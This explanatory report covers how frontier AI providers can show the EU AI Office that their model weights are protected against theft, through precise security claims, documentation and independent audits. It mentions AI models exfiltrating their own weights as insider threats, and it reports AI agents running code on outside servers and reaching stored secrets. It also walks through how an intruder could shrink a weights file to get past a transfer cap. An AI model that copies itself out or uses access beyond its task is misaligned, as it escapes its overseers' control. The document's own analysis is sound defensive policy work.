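# Showing the EU AI Office that a frontier AI model is secure without exposing its defences

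## The duty to secure frontier models and the problem of proving it

The AI Act, the European Union's law on artificial intelligence, places special duties on companies that offer the most capable general-purpose AI models in the EU. General-purpose models can do many different tasks, and include the large language models behind chatbots and coding agents. One duty is to protect the most capable models against theft, leaks and unauthorised access. The companies must also be able to show the European Commission, which supervises them through its AI Office, that this protection is good enough. The documents most likely to convince an official, such as descriptions of the defences and reports on their weak points, would also help an attacker.

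### What a thief would get

A trained model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called weights or parameters. Training adjusts these numbers until the model performs well, and anyone who copies them can run the model.

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, compares the cost of producing weights with the cost of using them. Reported training costs were $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who has the weights avoids that expense but still needs computers to run the model, at an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (roughly 750 words). The thief also needs the architecture, which is the structure of the network before training, but may be able to infer it from the weights. Both models are now old, but the gap between the two costs is so wide that the exact figures hardly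 matter.

The thief also escapes the company's safeguards. A provider that runs a model on its own servers can refuse requests, watch for misuse and close accounts, but it can't do any of this on someone else's machine, and it can't recall a stolen copy. RAND counted at least one case by early 2024, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing press reports about a Meta model and a Mistral model.

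Both a model's weights and the know-how behind it are worth stealing. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) describes this know-how as much harder to contain than weights. A company can keep weights on a few guarded servers, while know-how is spread across code, documents, conversations and people's heads. Stolen weights can also reveal some of the techniques that produced them.

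Distillation, which means collecting a model's outputs and training another model on them, lets rivals copy some of a model's capabilities without breaking in. Townsend (2026) reported in *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* that three US agencies (the NSA, CISA and the FBI) said China-based AI companies were using distillation against American models. Securing the weights does not prevent this, so the warning is evidence of how much others want these capabilities, but weak evidence of how often anyone steals weights.

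### How a theft works

Security specialists call the person or group behind an attack a threat actor. Threat actors look for a vulnerability, which may be a flaw in a program, a badly configured server or an employee who will open a malicious attachment. They use the vulnerability, or stolen credentials such as passwords and access keys, to get into one machine. From there they work towards the systems that hold the model's weights so that they can copy the weights out, which is called exfiltration.

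A control is any measure the company takes against an attacker. EU documents call it a security mitigation. Some controls prevent attacks, such as encryption, a second login factor or a guard at the door of the data centre. Others detect them, such as an alert when somebody copies model weights to a device the company does not manage.

The size of frontier models helps the defender. They take up terabytes, and if a company caps the traffic leaving its storage systems at one megabyte per second, a single terabyte takes about eleven and a half days to get out, which gives the security team time to notice. The company cannot just disconnect the machines, because customers use the models online around the clock. But as RAND pointed out, it can put a narrow interface in front of the weights, because most uses of a model do not require anyone to read the whole weights file.

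### What the law requires

Article 55(1)(d) of the EU AI Act obliges providers to "ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. The duty therefore covers physical security, such as locks and cameras, as well as firewalls.

The article does not define "adequate". The recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the front of an EU law, help interpret it but create no duties of their own. Under the EU AI Act's *Recital 115*, providers should consider accidental leaks, unauthorised releases, circumvention of safety measures, cyberattacks, unauthorised access and theft. The recital suggests securing weights, algorithms, servers and data sets in ways that suit the circumstances and the risks. The EU AI Act's *Recital 114* adds that the duty is the same whether a provider offers the model by itself or inside a product.

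The law has no security checklist, so a provider has to argue that its protection is adequate for its particular model, and an official has to decide whether the argument is sound.

Most providers use the Code of Practice to show that their models are secure. Independent experts drafted this voluntary code, and the European Commission published it in July 2025. Its *Safety & Security Chapter* covers security. Signatories may rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised European standard appears. A provider that follows neither the Code nor such a standard must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess.

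Under Article 55(2), only following harmonised standards gives a company a "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators will assume it complies with the Act. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, wrote that the Code offers this presumption, but the Article does not support that reading. Signing the Code gives a company an accepted way to make its case, though the Commission can still find that case inadequate.

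### Who must comply, and since when

The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a provider is the company that develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name, wherever the company is headquartered. Offering the model through an online interface counts as placing it on the market. Some purely internal uses also count, such as when the model is essential to a service the company sells.

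The security duty covers only models "with systemic risk", roughly those that match or exceed the most advanced models in capability. The Act presumes this of any model whose training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps). The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model reaching that threshold, or of learning that it will. The provider may argue in the notification that its model is not that capable. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. Publishing a model under an open-source licence does not remove the additional duties.

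The experts who chaired the chapter's drafting assumed that these rules would bind only about 5 to 15 providers, but warned that hundreds of models might cross the threshold within a few years if the Commission left it unchanged.

The Code narrows the group further by letting signatories exclude from the security commitment any model that is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download. This is presumably because nobody gains much by stealing a model worse than one available for free. Each time someone publishes a stronger open model, some guarded models drop out of the commitment. Article 55(1)(d) has no such exception, so a provider outside the Code would have to persuade the Commission that weak protection is adequate for a weak model.

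The Act defines the AI Office as a function of the Commission, and every reference to the AI Office in the Act is legally a reference to the Commission.

Under Article 113 of the EU AI Act, the duties took effect a year before the means of enforcing them. Providers whose models were already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission's FAQ.

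| Date | What changed or will change |
| --- | --- |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties apply to models placed on the market from this day |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission can enforce the duties, including through fines |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for models already on the market before 2 August 2025 |

Lawmakers postponed other parts of the Act in 2026, but WSGR Data Advisor, a law firm's publication, confirmed that enforcement would still start in August 2026.

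For the first year, the AI Office promised to treat signatories as acting in good faith even if they had not yet put every commitment into practice. It held what it calls technical compliance dialogues with providers. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the European Commission said these dialogues were still the "first tool of choice" and reported that most of the relevant providers had signed the Code. The Commission now also has formal powers to demand information, examine a model, require a provider to reduce risks, and restrict or recall a model.

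It can also impose fines under the EU AI Act's *Article 101* of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or EUR 15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the maximum for companies with a turnover above EUR 500 million, so a company with a turnover of EUR 10 billion could be fined up to EUR 300 million. A provider can be fined for poor security, or for intentionally or negligently supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a formal request. A company that gives vague answers to protect its defences therefore risks a fine even if its security is good.

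### Which attackers count

Security depends on who the attacker is, so signatories must set a Security Goal that states which threat actors their measures are meant to stop. The goal must cover at least two groups described in the Code's glossary, and any other attackers the company should expect given its models' current and probable future capabilities.

One group is outside attackers who do not work for a state, such as a serious criminal gang. The drafters assume about ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to EUR 1 million on one operation. These attackers already own major attack infrastructure but start with no access to the target.

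It is best read as a minimum. Somebody willing to pay a tenth of GPT-4's reported training cost for a copy of a comparable model could fund such an operation about seven times over. The description is also in terms of people and money, and it does not specify how to count the AI agents that ten people might use. The glossary does not define state attackers. They are covered, if at all, as "other expected threat actors", although RAND thought it necessary to consider high-priority state operations when planning to protect frontier models.

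The other group is insiders. The Code's definition includes senior managers, researchers, disgruntled employees and industrial spies who get hired, and it also covers accidental leaks. More unusually, it includes AI models that copy their own weights out of storage, which is called self-exfiltration. If a signatory's model is involved in a serious breach of that kind, the company must normally send the AI Office a first report within five days of learning of the involvement.

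According to International Business Times' *OpenAI's Models Were Already Breaking Rules* (2026), AI agents from OpenAI ran code on 41 production servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, and also got into OpenAI's own systems, where they reached hundreds of stored secrets. The Code prescribes background checks for staff who can reach unreleased weights, but these checks don't help when the insider is an AI model. The corresponding measure for models is to isolate them in sandboxes, which are closed environments with limited connections to other systems.

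### Why proving it is hard

A provider's security file is all the material that describes and tests its defences, wherever the company keeps it. Signatories must share some of this file with the AI Office in a Model Report, which covers the Security Goal and every security measure they have put in place. They may redact only what national security law obliges them to withhold. The public version is a summary, and the drafters plainly saw the danger in publication, because they let signatories remove details that would weaken the defences. A confidential copy at the AI Office carries a smaller risk of the same kind, since an intruder could still steal it even though Article 78 of the Act requires the Commission to keep it confidential.

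RAND argued that companies have good reason to develop their security plans in private, since they cannot responsibly share much of what goes into them. It also argued that when a theft could harm the public, one security team's idiosyncratic view of the risks affects everyone, so outsiders need some way to examine it.

Suppose a provider draws a diagram of its network showing the servers that store the weights, the only two systems allowed to connect to them, and the checkpoint that all traffic has to pass. An official needs to know that no path leads straight from an office laptop to the weights, and she can see that from the diagram. But a thief who gets the diagram learns which servers to aim for and which two systems to break into first. The attackers in the Code's definition start with no access and have a few months, and the diagram could save them much of the searching.

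The official also has to find out whether the diagram is accurate. The company drew it, perhaps a year ago, and engineers often change networks. She would need someone to compare it with the real system.

Even an accurate diagram may not be enough, because it shows how the parts connect but not whether the checkpoint blocked what it should have throughout the year, or whether ten professionals with a million euros could get past it.

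Another question is who else could see the evidence a provider submits, which depends on where the copies are, who can open them and how well those places are guarded. Removing details can make a leak less harmful but also make the evidence harder to check. If the provider removes the server names from a diagram, for example, the official can no longer match it to the machines.

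## Writing the security claim and documenting the measures

For an official to be able to check a security claim, the company must name the asset it is protecting, the attacker, the period and the residual risk, which is the risk that remains even when every control works as intended. Nobody can check the sentence "our model is secure", because it omits these details.

### What the claim should specify

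The recitals of the EU AI Act mention algorithms, servers and data sets as well as weights, so a provider whose claim covers only weights should say so. The provider should also list the model versions the claim covers. A model usually has many versions, and the glossary of the European Commission's Code includes the most advanced ones with few or no safeguards. A thief would prefer those because they are less likely to refuse dangerous requests, but a claim about "the production model" leaves them out. Models used only in-house are another likely gap. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warned that companies can't assume such models fall outside the Act.

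To describe the attacker, a signatory can start from its Security Goal. The Code specifies the size and budget of the outside group that the goal must cover (about ten professionals with up to EUR 1 million), so writing "sophisticated attackers" instead would make the claim vaguer than the Code.

The period a security claim covers is easy to get wrong because the duty lasts much longer than any test. *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025), a summary of the Commission's guidance by the non-profit Future of Life Institute, says a provider's duties begin with the pre-training run, the first large stage of training. Under the Code, the security commitment then lasts until the company publishes the weights for download or securely deletes them. A claim therefore needs separate dates for the protection the company promises and for the months in which it took measurements.

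Residual risk is probably what companies least want to write down. Measure 7.2 of the Code requires a signatory to justify why the risks from its model are acceptable, and to name foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. A signatory must also describe the limitations of its safety mitigations, such as filters on a model's answers, but the Code has no matching requirement for security mitigations. A signatory could therefore complete the security part of its Model Report without admitting any weaknesses, and an official who wants to know about them will have to ask.

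A fictional provider might write:

> From 1 February to 31 July 2026, an outside group of the kind the Code describes could not have copied the complete weights of any version of Model X out of the company's systems. The claim does not cover state attackers, insiders or imitation of the model from its outputs. The company accepts a remaining risk from undiscovered flaws in its storage software.

An official can look for counterexamples to this claim, such as a test version on a server that the company forgot, and challenge its exclusions. The company needs a separate claim about insiders, because every Security Goal must cover them. It also needs one about state attackers, unless it can explain why it doesn't expect them.

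### Joining the claim to the evidence

Engineers who have to show that a nuclear plant or a railway signalling system is safe often write an assurance case. Its claims are statements that are either true or false. Its evidence consists of records such as test results, logs and inspection reports, and its argument explains why those records, if accurate, make the claims believable. The author breaks a large claim into smaller ones until each is narrow enough for evidence to settle.

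One of the smaller claims might be that an intruder who reaches the storage system can't get the whole weights file out before the security team stops the transfer. Suppose the company has a configuration record showing that the storage system sends out at most one megabyte per second, and drill records showing that the team cut off every suspicious transfer within two days. In two days at that rate, an intruder would get about 173 gigabytes, which is 17% of a one-terabyte file and not enough for a working model.

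Both records could be accurate and the claim could still be false. The argument relies on every route out of storage passing through the cap, the intruder being unable to raise the cap, and the file staying the same size. An intruder with computing power inside the network could store each number in 4 bits instead of 16. This would cut the file to a quarter of its size but somewhat reduce the model's quality. The transfer would then take just under three days instead of eleven and a half, and the security team's margin would shrink from more than nine days to less than one.

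An official who receives only the two records has to reconstruct this reasoning herself. If the provider writes it out, she can go straight to the weakest step and may need fewer documents.

### The security part of the Model Report

Measure 7.3(3) of the Code sets out what a signatory must tell the AI Office about security in its Model Report. Item (a) is the Security Goal. Because the goal depends on what the models can do, a signatory that keeps the same goal across two generations of models needs to explain why.

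Item (b) is a description of all the security mitigations the company has implemented. Appendix 4 of the Code is the natural checklist, with 25 entries on general network security, storage of weights, the software with access to them, insiders, and testing and monitoring. Plans don't belong under this item, even though the Code lets signatories phase measures in as a model becomes more capable. The Code has a separate item for new measures that signatories intend to add for future models. Giving every measure a start date keeps readers from mistaking a plan for a defence already in place.

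Item (c) is the argument that the measures meet the goal. Implementing everything in Appendix 4 is not enough, because Measure 6.2 calls for appropriate mitigations "including" those in the appendix, and the glossary defines "including" as introducing a minimum. A company could implement all 25 entries and still not meet the goal against the attackers it has named.

The same item covers how far the measures align with international standards or with guidance such as RAND's report on model weights. Aligning with these supports the argument but can't replace it. A certificate under ISO/IEC 27001, the best-known standard for managing information security, shows that an auditor found a working management system in a stated part of the company. That part may not include the research servers, and the certificate doesn't show that the system would stop ten professionals.

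Labels taken from guidance have a similar weakness. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a template from an organisation that evaluates AI models. It requires a company to reach SL3, the third of RAND's five security levels, before developing a model that succeeds half the time at hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. The template describes SL3 as preventing theft by "most malicious attackers", but an official can't tell from that phrase whether "most" includes the Code's group of ten. METR also cautioned that the sample mitigations might not be sufficient for the risks it paired them with.

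Item (d) concerns deviations from the measures in Appendix 4, which pairs each objective with a measure for achieving it. Measure 6.2 lets a signatory replace a listed measure, for example because its infrastructure is different, but the signatory must still meet the objective. The Model Report must then justify how the replacement does so.

The entry on weights in use, for example, has the objective of preventing unauthorised access while the model is running. Its measure is confidential computing, in which the hardware shields data in memory and proves which software it is running. If one of a provider's data centres has older chips that can't do this, the provider would do better to justify the exception in detail than to write "We use equivalent controls". It would name the data centre, describe what it uses instead (say, machines that accept only approved software and allow no administrator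 to log in) and admit that somebody with physical access to the machine might still read its memory. It would then explain what makes such access unlikely and give the date on which it will replace the chips.

Some measures, including confidential computing, apply only "as appropriate". The glossary defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or mitigating systemic risk, which makes it harder to justify omitting a measure for convenience. A provider could still argue that a measure isn't appropriate for it, so leaving it out is not a deviation and needs no justification. A careful provider will treat the omission as a deviation and explain it.

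### Records the company keeps

The AI Office can request a larger body of documentation that supports the Model Report. Measure 10.1 of the Code requires signatories to keep detailed, up-to-date descriptions of the model's architecture, its integration into AI systems, its evaluations and its safety mitigations, but not its security mitigations. The drafters may have wanted to avoid having each company keep a detailed description of its defences on file. However, the Code gives no reason for the omission, and the required description of the architecture would also be useful to a thief.

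A general clause in the same measure partly fills the gap. Signatories must keep track of the processes, measures and key decisions involved in assessing and mitigating systemic risk, and of their reasons for relying on particular practices. The glossary includes security mitigations among systemic risk mitigations, so the clause covers them. The duty is looser, though, because signatories don't have to write a detailed description in advance or keep the records in one place, as long as they can compile them on request.

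The Code is less clear about how long a provider must keep these records. Its ten-year retention rule comes after the four detailed descriptions and before the general clause, so a provider could read it as applying only to the descriptions. That reading would be risky, because a company that deletes its monitoring results after ninety days can't show in November that a control worked in February.

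The general clause also bears on an objection from Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*. She argued that safety depends on findings and also on decisions, such as what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and that nothing compels providers to disclose these as decisions. She proposed a public taxonomy that would make the choices visible without prescribing them. For signatories she somewhat overstates the problem, because the AI Office can ask for key decisions and the reasons behind some of them. But it cannot ask a specific question about a decision it does not know exists. A provider can help by recording decisions such as leaving a group of servers out of a test, along with who made them, when and why.

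Annex XI of the Act sets the minimum content of the technical documentation for general-purpose models, and the text on the Future of Life Institute's *Annex XI* page has no item on protecting the model from theft. Two items for systemic-risk models come close. One covers adversarial testing, such as red teaming, but it appears alongside alignment and fine-tuning and evidently means testing how the model behaves, not attacking the company's network. The other is a description of how software components fit together, which needn't mention who can open the weights file. A provider could therefore complete the annex without telling an official anything about its security.

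### One control at three levels of detail

The first entry in Appendix 4.2 shows how much depends on the level of detail. Its objective is accountability for all stored copies of the weights, and its measure is a secure internal register of every device and location that holds them. A company that doesn't know where its copies are can't protect them all. The fictional provider could describe its register like this:

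> The company keeps account of every stored copy of Model X's weights.

An official can conclude from this only that the company has accepted the objective, not that it has acted on it. An attacker learns nothing from the sentence, because the Code publicly sets the same objective for all signatories.

The provider could instead describe the control and its measured results:

> Since 1 February 2026, an automated register has listed every storage location that holds all or part of Model X's weights. Each Sunday, a scan compares the register with the files on company storage. The 26 scans up to 26 July covered 98% of that storage. They found about 400 copies, three of which were missing from the register. Staff deleted or registered each of the three within nine days of its creation. The scan does not cover employee laptops.

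If the figures are right, the control ran for six months and failed occasionally, and the company noticed the failures. The official can now ask what is on the other 2% of storage, who made the three copies, and why the company needs 400. She also knows that a copy on a thief's computer would never appear in the register, because the scan searches only the company's own storage. To assess that risk, she needs evidence about a different control, the alerts that go off when somebody copies weights to an unmanaged device.

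An attacker who obtained this version would learn that a new copy might go unnoticed for several days and that the scan misses some storage, but not which storage. The provider could reveal still less by writing "weekly" instead of "each Sunday", without making the description less useful to the official.

At the most detailed level, the provider hands over the register itself and the scan's configuration. These give each server's name, each file's path, the accounts that can read it, and the rules of the scan, including the folders it skips. The official could pick twenty entries and have somebody compare them with the machines. She could also check whether the scan would recognise a copy that was compressed or split into pieces. An attacker who obtained these documents would learn which servers to target, whose password to steal and where to hide a copy.

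The extra detail is useful as evidence only to someone who can compare it with the real systems. To an official in Brussels, 400 server names prove little more than the number 400, but a thief could use the names immediately. The middle version therefore seems best for the Model Report. Measure 7.3(3) calls for a description of the measures and how they meet the goal, and the Code's recitals tie the level of detail to the size of the risk. The company can keep the full register until someone has a reason to inspect it and a safe way to do so.

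### What documents can't show

A written policy is evidence of what a company intended. A configuration file is better evidence, but it shows only how a system was set up at one moment. Records from the whole period can show operating effectiveness, meaning that a control worked throughout the period and not only when someone checked it.

The Code requires signatories to check at least every six months who is authorised to access the weights. To show that these checks took place, a provider could submit the dates of the last two, the number of accounts that staff reviewed and the number they removed. Submitting its policy would only repeat the requirement. The official would still be relying on the company's own figures, which an independent reviewer can test.

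Some signs that a document describes less than it seems to are visible without any access to the company's systems:

- The scope is undefined. "All critical systems" means little unless the company lists them or explains how it decided which ones are critical.
- Dates are missing, or the text slips into the future tense. "Access will be reviewed regularly" may describe something that has never happened.
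- There are no recorded exceptions. A company with hundreds of copies of its weights and a control that has never once failed may simply not be looking. An official can ask how it would have noticed a failure, and whether anyone has planted an unregistered test file to see if the scan finds it.
- Percentages lack a total. "98% coverage" could refer to storage capacity, servers or files, and the missing 2% could be where the weights are.
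- The wording follows Appendix 4 almost exactly, which suggests that somebody wrote it from the Code and not from the systems.
- Two successive reports contain the same security text although the company has opened a new data centre in between.

None of these proves that the security is poor, since good engineers often write bad documents. They are reasons to ask for records.

### Providers that have not signed

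Most of the leading Western companies have signed the Code. In September 2026, the list on the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page had 21 names, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so its position on security is the same as theirs. Meta was not on the list, and Bertuzzi (2025) had reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that it declined to sign. Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek were not listed either. The list is a slightly imperfect guide, because new signatures can take time to appear and companies without systemic-risk models may leave out the security chapter.

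Several of the absent companies have published the weights of major models. Once weights are public, there is little left to steal, but the Act's duty also covers the months before publication and any models the companies keep private.

A non-signatory has to make its own case under Article 55(2). The European Commission expects it to report the measures it has implemented and explain how they ensure compliance, for instance by comparing them with the Code in a gap analysis. It may also receive more requests for information and access to its models, because the AI Office starts out knowing less about it. A signatory may withdraw at any time, and is then in the same position.

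There is a public precedent for the format. Stelling, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act’s GPAI Code of Practice*, compared the measures in the Code's third draft with what leading AI companies had already committed to or were doing. A provider would have to use the final text and add evidence that its own measures work. Two rows of its analysis might look like this:

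| Measure in the Code | What the provider does | Gap | Why protection is still adequate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Register of all locations that store weights | Allows weights on 12 servers only, with no separate register | No history of past copies | Storage software blocks copying elsewhere and logs each attempt |
| Access check at least every six months | Checks access once a year | Former project members may keep access for up to a year | No good reason; the provider will move to six-monthly checks by March |

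The second row makes the first more credible, because a provider that finds every one of its gaps harmless probably hasn't looked very hard.

The table only compares measures with measures, so the provider must also say which attackers those measures would stop. Article 55 doesn't oblige a non-signatory to plan for the attacker described in the Code, ten professionals with EUR 1 million. But according to GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, the Code informs how the Commission assesses the alternatives that non-signatories choose. A provider that plans for a weaker attacker should therefore expect to explain why the stronger one would not target it.

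## Using independent security audits as evidence

Nearly everything in a provider's security file comes from the provider. An audit adds the judgement of an outsider who has compared the documents with the real systems. It can also reduce how much the provider has to disclose. For example, an auditor at the data centre can check twenty entries in the register of weights against the machines and report how many matched. This gives the AI Office evidence that the register is accurate without giving it the list of servers.

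### How an audit works

Suppose the provider of Model X requires a second employee to approve every request for access to the weights, and hires an auditor to test this control. The provider and the auditor first agree on the scope, meaning which systems, model versions and months the audit covers. If the scope leaves out the research servers, the report's findings don't apply to them, however careful the audit was.

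The auditor also needs criteria for judging what he finds. He can check whether anybody opened the weights without a second person's approval, but a criterion such as "access is appropriate" gives him almost nothing to test. Unless the criteria include the provider's Security Goal, the audit won't test whether the controls meet it.

The auditor then tests the design by asking whether the control would work if everybody followed it. He traces one request through the system, reads the configuration and looks for ways around the control. He might find that an administrator with two accounts can approve his own requests, a flaw that six months of perfect records would not make up for.

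Auditors usually test operating effectiveness on a sample. Suppose staff made 2,000 requests in six months and the auditor checks 25 of them at random. If 20 of the 2,000 went through without approval, there is a 78% chance that the sample contains none of them. The auditor would have to check about 280 requests for a 95% chance of catching at least one. Financial auditors can often accept this risk because a few wrong invoices hardly change a company's accounts, but a thief may need only one unapproved request. Since this control leaves electronic records, a script could check all 2,000 requests, and an official can reasonably ask why the auditor didn't use one.

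Even checking every access request would miss anyone who reached the weights without making one. The auditor should therefore start from the storage system's log of who opened the files and trace each entry back to an approval.

Auditors call each failure they find an exception. A good report describes the exceptions as well as counting them, because three unapproved requests during an outage, which a manager reviewed the next morning, are less worrying than three that nobody can explain.

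The auditor finally gives an opinion, which may be clean, qualified (clean except for a stated problem) or adverse. An auditor who couldn't get enough evidence can decline to give one. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), led by Miles Brundage of the research institute AVERI, proposes that auditors draw adverse inferences when an AI company refuses access without good reason. An official who reads only the opinion misses the tests and the exceptions, which are usually more informative.

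### Certificates, snapshots and reports on a period

Promise Legal's *SOC 2 Compliance Roadmap for Startups (2025)* describes SOC 2 as a security audit standard for service organisations, such as cloud companies. The organisation being audited describes its system and controls, and an accounting firm examines them against criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants.

A SOC 2 Type I report covers the design of the controls on a single date. If that date is 31 July, staff could switch off an approval system on 1 August and the report would still be accurate. A Type II report also covers whether the controls worked over a period, often six to twelve months, and it lists the auditor's tests and their results. Only a Type II report is much use to an official who wants to know whether the controls worked in practice.

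A certificate contains far less information than a full audit report. The stated scope of an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate may be only "the development and operation of the customer interface", which leaves out the training cluster.

Type II reports have scope problems too, because the company decides what counts as part of the system. Many also leave out the controls of the company's cloud supplier because the supplier has its own report. If a provider keeps its weights in a rented data centre, the guards there may be covered only in the supplier's report, so the official will need both reports.

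Reports also go out of date. A Type II report for February to July can't cover a data centre that opened in September. Companies often fill the gap with a "bridge letter" stating that nothing important has changed, but this is only the company's own claim. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors state the conditions each conclusion depends on, and downgrade the conclusion when one of those conditions changes materially.

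### What the Code lets a provider withhold

Appendix 4.5 of the Code requires signatories to obtain assurance that their security measures meet the Security Goal. Its first entry calls for outside validation "if internal expertise is inadequate", through "regular independent external security reviews as appropriate to mitigate systemic risks".

Each provider judges its own expertise, so one with a large and respected security team could conclude that it never needs an outside review. As with the Code's other conditional measures, it could then skip the review without explaining why in its Model Report. A provider that does want reviews can still decide how often counts as "regular" and how much depth is "appropriate".

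The condition seems to address the wrong problem, since outsiders are useful largely because they have less to lose by reporting bad news. Boeing had the necessary expertise. As Brundage and colleagues recount, the American aviation regulator had delegated so much authority that Boeing certified 96% of the parts of its 737 MAX itself. Two of these aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. Internal surveys found that 39% of the Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the regulator's interests in this work perceived undue pressure from management.

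The drafters had some reason to be cautious, because every outsider who reviews the defences learns about them, and few firms know how to assess the protection of model weights. A provider might reasonably decide that a poor review is worse than none, but an official would want to know about that decision.

The Code is stricter about independent evaluation of a model's behaviour than about independent security review. Signatories must use independent evaluators to test behaviour unless the model is similar to one already accepted as safe or a proper search finds nobody qualified. If no independent evaluator took part, Measure 7.4 requires the signatory to explain why. It requires no explanation for a missing security review, so a signatory whose Model Report contains no review may not have had one or may have withheld it.

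Measure 7.4 does require signatories to supply outside security reviews, with several qualifications:

| Words in the Code | What a provider could withhold | What an official can ask |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "any available reports" | Findings that a reviewer gave orally or left in draft | Did any reviewer stop short of a final report, and why? |
| "pursuant to Appendix 4.5" | A review for customers, insurers or investors | Which outsiders have reviewed security for any purpose in the past two years? |
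| "existing confidentiality" obligations | Any report whose contract forbids sharing | What does the clause say, and has the provider asked the auditor to waive it? |
| "control over the publication of their findings" | A report that the auditor doesn't want to publish | Does the auditor also object to a confidential reading? |
| "independent external party" | A critical report by a firm with ties to the provider | Which reviews did the provider leave out because of such ties? |

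Confidentiality is the widest of these gaps because the provider agrees to the contract that creates the obligation. It could sign a secrecy clause and, a month later, rely on it to withhold the audit report. Under the Code's recitals, signatories are to interpret every measure in light of its aim of assessing and mitigating systemic risk. Relying on the clause would therefore be hard to defend, but an official may need months to win the argument. The ban on redactions in Measure 7.7 doesn't help either, because it governs what is in the Model Report, and the provider's position is that the audit report never belonged there.

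The glossary defines "independent external" as having no financial, operational or management dependence on the signatory and being free from its control in reaching conclusions. A very strict reading could exclude any auditor the provider pays. It makes more sense to distinguish payment from dependence, since a firm that earns 1% of its revenue from a provider can afford to lose the work, while one that earns 40% can't. Oddly, under either reading, the provider has a weaker duty to hand over a report from a less independent auditor.

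An official may find the results of security audits in what a signatory's board receives. Measure 8.1 requires signatories to give their supervisory board, or a similar body, internal and "as appropriate" external assurance that risk management is adequate. The official can ask which security reviews the board saw and what it decided after reading them.

### Writing the contract so that the AI Office can read the report

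A provider can avoid most of these difficulties if it settles them before the audit begins. The Code already has a partial model. Signatories may arrange for outside evaluators to tell the AI Office directly what access and resources they had. A security contract could extend this to the findings:

> The auditor may give the AI Office the complete report, including the tests, the exceptions and the company's responses, through a secure channel that the AI Office specifies, and may answer the AI Office's questions without the company present. The company may point out factual errors in a draft but may not change the conclusions. It owes the full fee whatever the auditor concludes. Only the auditor may publish findings, and only after removing details that would help an attacker. Working papers that identify systems or accounts stay on the company's premises for five years, and the auditor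 can consult them there.

The permission to share covers only the AI Office, which keeps the number of readers small. The auditor may explain an exception more frankly without his client present, so it is useful to talk to him alone. The contract treats working papers differently from the report because they contain the screenshots, account names and server lists that would be most useful to a thief. The company must also be unable to alter these papers undetected. The auditor can ensure this, for example, by keeping a digital fingerprint of each file.

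If the audit has already taken place, a short letter of consent from both sides is enough. The provider should check whether the report also contains its cloud supplier's confidential information, because the supplier may have to consent as well. SOC 2 reports restrict who may read them, but this may be less of an obstacle than it looks, because the usual wording includes regulators who know enough to understand the reports.

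### How much access an auditor needs

Audits differ in depth, and an official can't judge an audit's depth from the word "audit" on a report's cover. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how deep an audit went. They propose that audits cover information security along with misuse, unintended model behaviour and social harms. They describe the cost estimates as very uncertain.

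| Level | Length and cost | Access | What auditors can miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AAL-1 | A few weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Queries to several model versions; written statements; some staff interviews | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2 | Several months; about $1 million or more | Part of the model's internals; security documents; past incidents; interviews across departments | Problems in systems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud |
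| AAL-3 | Several years; several million dollars a year | The full model; any system, process or decision; internal messages about safety and security | Compromised monitoring tools; collusion among several parties |
| AAL-4 | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs throughout; short-notice inspections by several independent teams | Entirely new methods of evasion |

The proposal recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. AAL-1 is of little use for judging protection against theft, because its auditors mostly query the model and read the company's documents. They may learn that the model can write malicious code, but very little about who can open the weights file. At AAL-2, auditors can detect basic failures of security controls. They would directly verify every material part of the company's security protocols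 only at AAL-3. In January 2026, the proposal estimated that AAL-2 would become feasible by the middle of the year, and AAL-3 possibly by early 2027 if companies and funders invested soon.

An AAL-2 auditor still assumes that the company is not actively deceiving him. An official who relies on his report makes the same assumption.

Deeper access also makes auditors targets for hacking or bribery, because they can examine any system. The proposal suggests letting auditors work only on company premises or on monitored devices, and dividing the work so that each sees only a part. Several of its authors belong to organisations that assess AI companies and could gain from more auditing, so the cost and readiness estimates warrant some caution, although the table openly lists what each level would miss.

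### What audits of frontier developers have covered

Outsiders can learn little about the security of model weights from published audits. In March 2025, *Anthropic’s Claude 3.7 Sonnet is the most secure model yet* (Lazzaro, 2025) reported on an "independent audit" by the British firm Holistic AI, which tested whether users could talk the model out of its safeguards. Resisting such attempts is a legitimate meaning of "secure", but the result has no bearing on whether somebody could steal the weights.

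According to Brundage and colleagues, some leading developers hire conventional security auditors, for example for SOC 2, but outside review of AI-specific protections, including those for model weights, is far less developed.

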